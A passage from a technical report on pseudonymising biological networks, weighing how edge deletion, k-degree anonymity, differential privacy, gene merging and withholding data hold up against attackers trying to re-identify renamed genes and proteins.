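Randomly deleting edges protects the names only if a large share of the edges is removed. Suppose the attacker has the complete 2018 BioGRID human network, with 17,200 proteins and an average of 32.8 partners per protein, and the publisher releases a copy with some edges deleted. By the random-graph threshold given earlier, the attacker needs about 30% of the edges to recover every name. The publisher would therefore have to delete about 70% just to prevent complete recovery, and the attacker could still identify many of the proteins.

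*Quantification of De-anonymization Risks in Social Networks* (2017) considers a method that deletes some edges at random and adds the same number elsewhere. It concludes that re-identification is theoretically possible when the noise is below 0.25.

An attacker may also be able to remove the false edges. *Towards Plausible Graph Anonymization* (2017) scores each edge's plausibility from the graph's structure, and uses the scores to recover the original graph from versions protected by k-degree anonymity or differential privacy. Choosing more plausible false edges reduced the attack's performance by up to 35%. In biology, however, a model or a researcher may mistake plausible false edges for real interactions.

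### k-degree anonymity

A graph is k-degree anonymous if every node has the same number of partners as at least k − 1 others. Liu and Terzi (2008), in *Towards Identity Anonymization on Graphs*, introduced a method that achieves this in two steps:

1. Sort the nodes by degree and divide them into groups of at least k. Raise every degree in a group to the highest one in it, choosing the groups so that the total increase is as small as possible.
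2. Build a graph with the new degrees that keeps as many of the original edges as possible.

On a network of 7,955 co-authors, two versions of the method that could also drop edges kept 99% and 91% of the original edges on average. The network's overall shape was damaged more. The exponent of its degree distribution, which is lower when highly connected nodes are more common, fell from 2.07 in the original to 1.97 at k = 20 and 1.22 at k = 100. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often a node's partners are linked to each other, changed by up to 0.24 at k = 100 with one version and hardly at all with the others. Liu and Terzi did not test biological networks, where large hubs would be hard to hide because, for example, the yeast protein with 3,603 partners would need at least one other protein with exactly as many.

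This protection works only against an attacker who knows nothing but degrees. The six-node graph used earlier to explain colour refinement is 2-degree anonymous, since its nodes have degrees 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. But an attacker with a named copy can still identify A and D with certainty from their partners' degrees.

### Differential privacy for graphs

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one item in the data. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if

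P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

for every set of results S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one item. A smaller ε means stronger protection. In edge privacy the item is a single edge, and in node privacy it is a node with all its edges.

A simple method for edge privacy goes through every pair of nodes and, with probability 1 / (1 + e^ε), removes the edge between them if there is one or adds one if there isn't. The table shows its effect on the BioGRID human network. The last two columns are for a protein with 32.8 partners and assume that the attacker has the original network and has already named those partners. They show how many of the partners should be linked to the pseudonym in the altered network if the attacker proposes the right name, and if the attacker proposes a wrong one.

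| ε | True edges kept | False edges added | Partners linked, right name | Partners linked, wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% | 6,700 | 32.8 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 988,000 | 32.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 39.7 million | 24.0 | 8.8 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 70.1 million | 17.2 | 15.6 |

At ε = 5, the network has more than three false edges for every true one, yet the right name can still be identified. This stops being possible only near ε = 0.1, when almost half of all possible pairs have an edge and the network is useless. The guarantee concerns whether one particular edge exists, but an attacker can identify a name by combining evidence from dozens of edges.

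Better methods add fewer false edges. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *PGB*, compared six of them on eight graphs, none of them biological, using 15 measures of how well the results preserved the original's properties, and found that no method was best in every case. One of the six, TmF, adds noise to every possible edge and keeps only the highest values, so the number of edges stays about right, but at small ε it loses most of the true edges. On a graph of Wikipedia votes, TmF was the best of the six on 11 measures at ε = 10 but on only three at ε = 0.1.

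Another of the six, DP-dK, keeps only noisy statistics about degrees and generates a new graph from them. This prevents an attacker from matching individual nodes, but a model can't learn anything about K4VZ9Q from the new graph because no node in it corresponds to K4VZ9Q. Node privacy is closer to what hiding a gene would require, but Liu and colleagues note that it reduces usefulness more, and only two of the 16 published methods they reviewed provide it.

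### Merging genes and withholding data

If all m members of a gene family share one pseudonym, an attacker who recognises the family can name a particular member only by guessing, with a 1 in m chance of being right. Merging HBA1 and HBA2 loses little information, because they make identical proteins. Merging all the haemoglobin genes would hide the change from fetal to adult haemoglobin around birth. The publisher should also keep the number of members secret, since a family of about 400 human genes is almost certainly the olfactory receptors.

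Merging works well for renamed genes because it hides each gene's name but leaves its role visible. Privacy methods for people are often meant to hide both. For example, *Structural Diversity for Resisting Community Identification in Published Social Networks* (2013) aims to prevent an attacker from learning which community a person belongs to, even if the attacker can't identify the person. Applying that protection to genes would remove much of what a scientific model is supposed to learn.

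Withholding a data type is the only countermeasure here that completely stops the attacks relying on it. The gene benchmark described earlier gives a rough idea of how much less useful the dataset becomes, since protein sequence models predicted Gene Ontology terms considerably better than Geneformer, an expression model. Much of that gap may come from differences between the models, but sequences clearly contain information that would be hard to replace.

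### Combined data and leaked anchors

When a defence protects only one type of data, an attacker can use another type to narrow the remaining candidates. Suppose a publisher makes an interaction graph 50-degree anonymous. An attacker who knows only a gene's degree has at least 50 candidates, and needs log₂ 50 = 5.6 bits to choose among 50. The earlier example of ten tissues, with genes silent in most of them, supplied 9.2 bits. Even if some of that information overlaps with the gene's degree, the attacker could often identify the gene from the expression table. The attacker could also use the table to spot false edges, since two proteins that are never active in the same tissue are unlikely to interact. In *De-SAG*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2016) study this problem for people, in theory and in experiments, by adding personal attributes to social networks.

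Testing a defence against only one attack can make it look safer than it is. In *SecGraph*, Ji, Li and colleagues tested 11 ways of anonymising graphs against 15 attacks, using an email network and a Facebook network. Every method was vulnerable to at least one attack and made the data less useful for at least one application.

A single leaked name can undo much of the protection that noise provides. Suppose the publisher deletes 20% of the edges in the BioGRID human network and adds the same number of false ones. A typical protein still has about 33 partners in the released graph, of which about 26 are real. If its name leaks, the attacker can look up its 33 known partners. Before the leak, each neighbouring pseudonym could have been any of 17,200 proteins. Now it has about an 80% chance of being one of those 33. Choosing among 33 takes only about five bits of information, which data from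 a few tissues may supply, and the attacker can then use each newly identified protein to identify its neighbours in the same way.

Planting false anchors is not a dependable defence either. The *SecGraph* experiments gave attackers sets of anchors with 4% to 48% wrong, and attacks that used the structure of the whole graph were more robust to these errors. Removing leftover names does not damage the measurements or relations, so finding and removing them should come before adding any noise.
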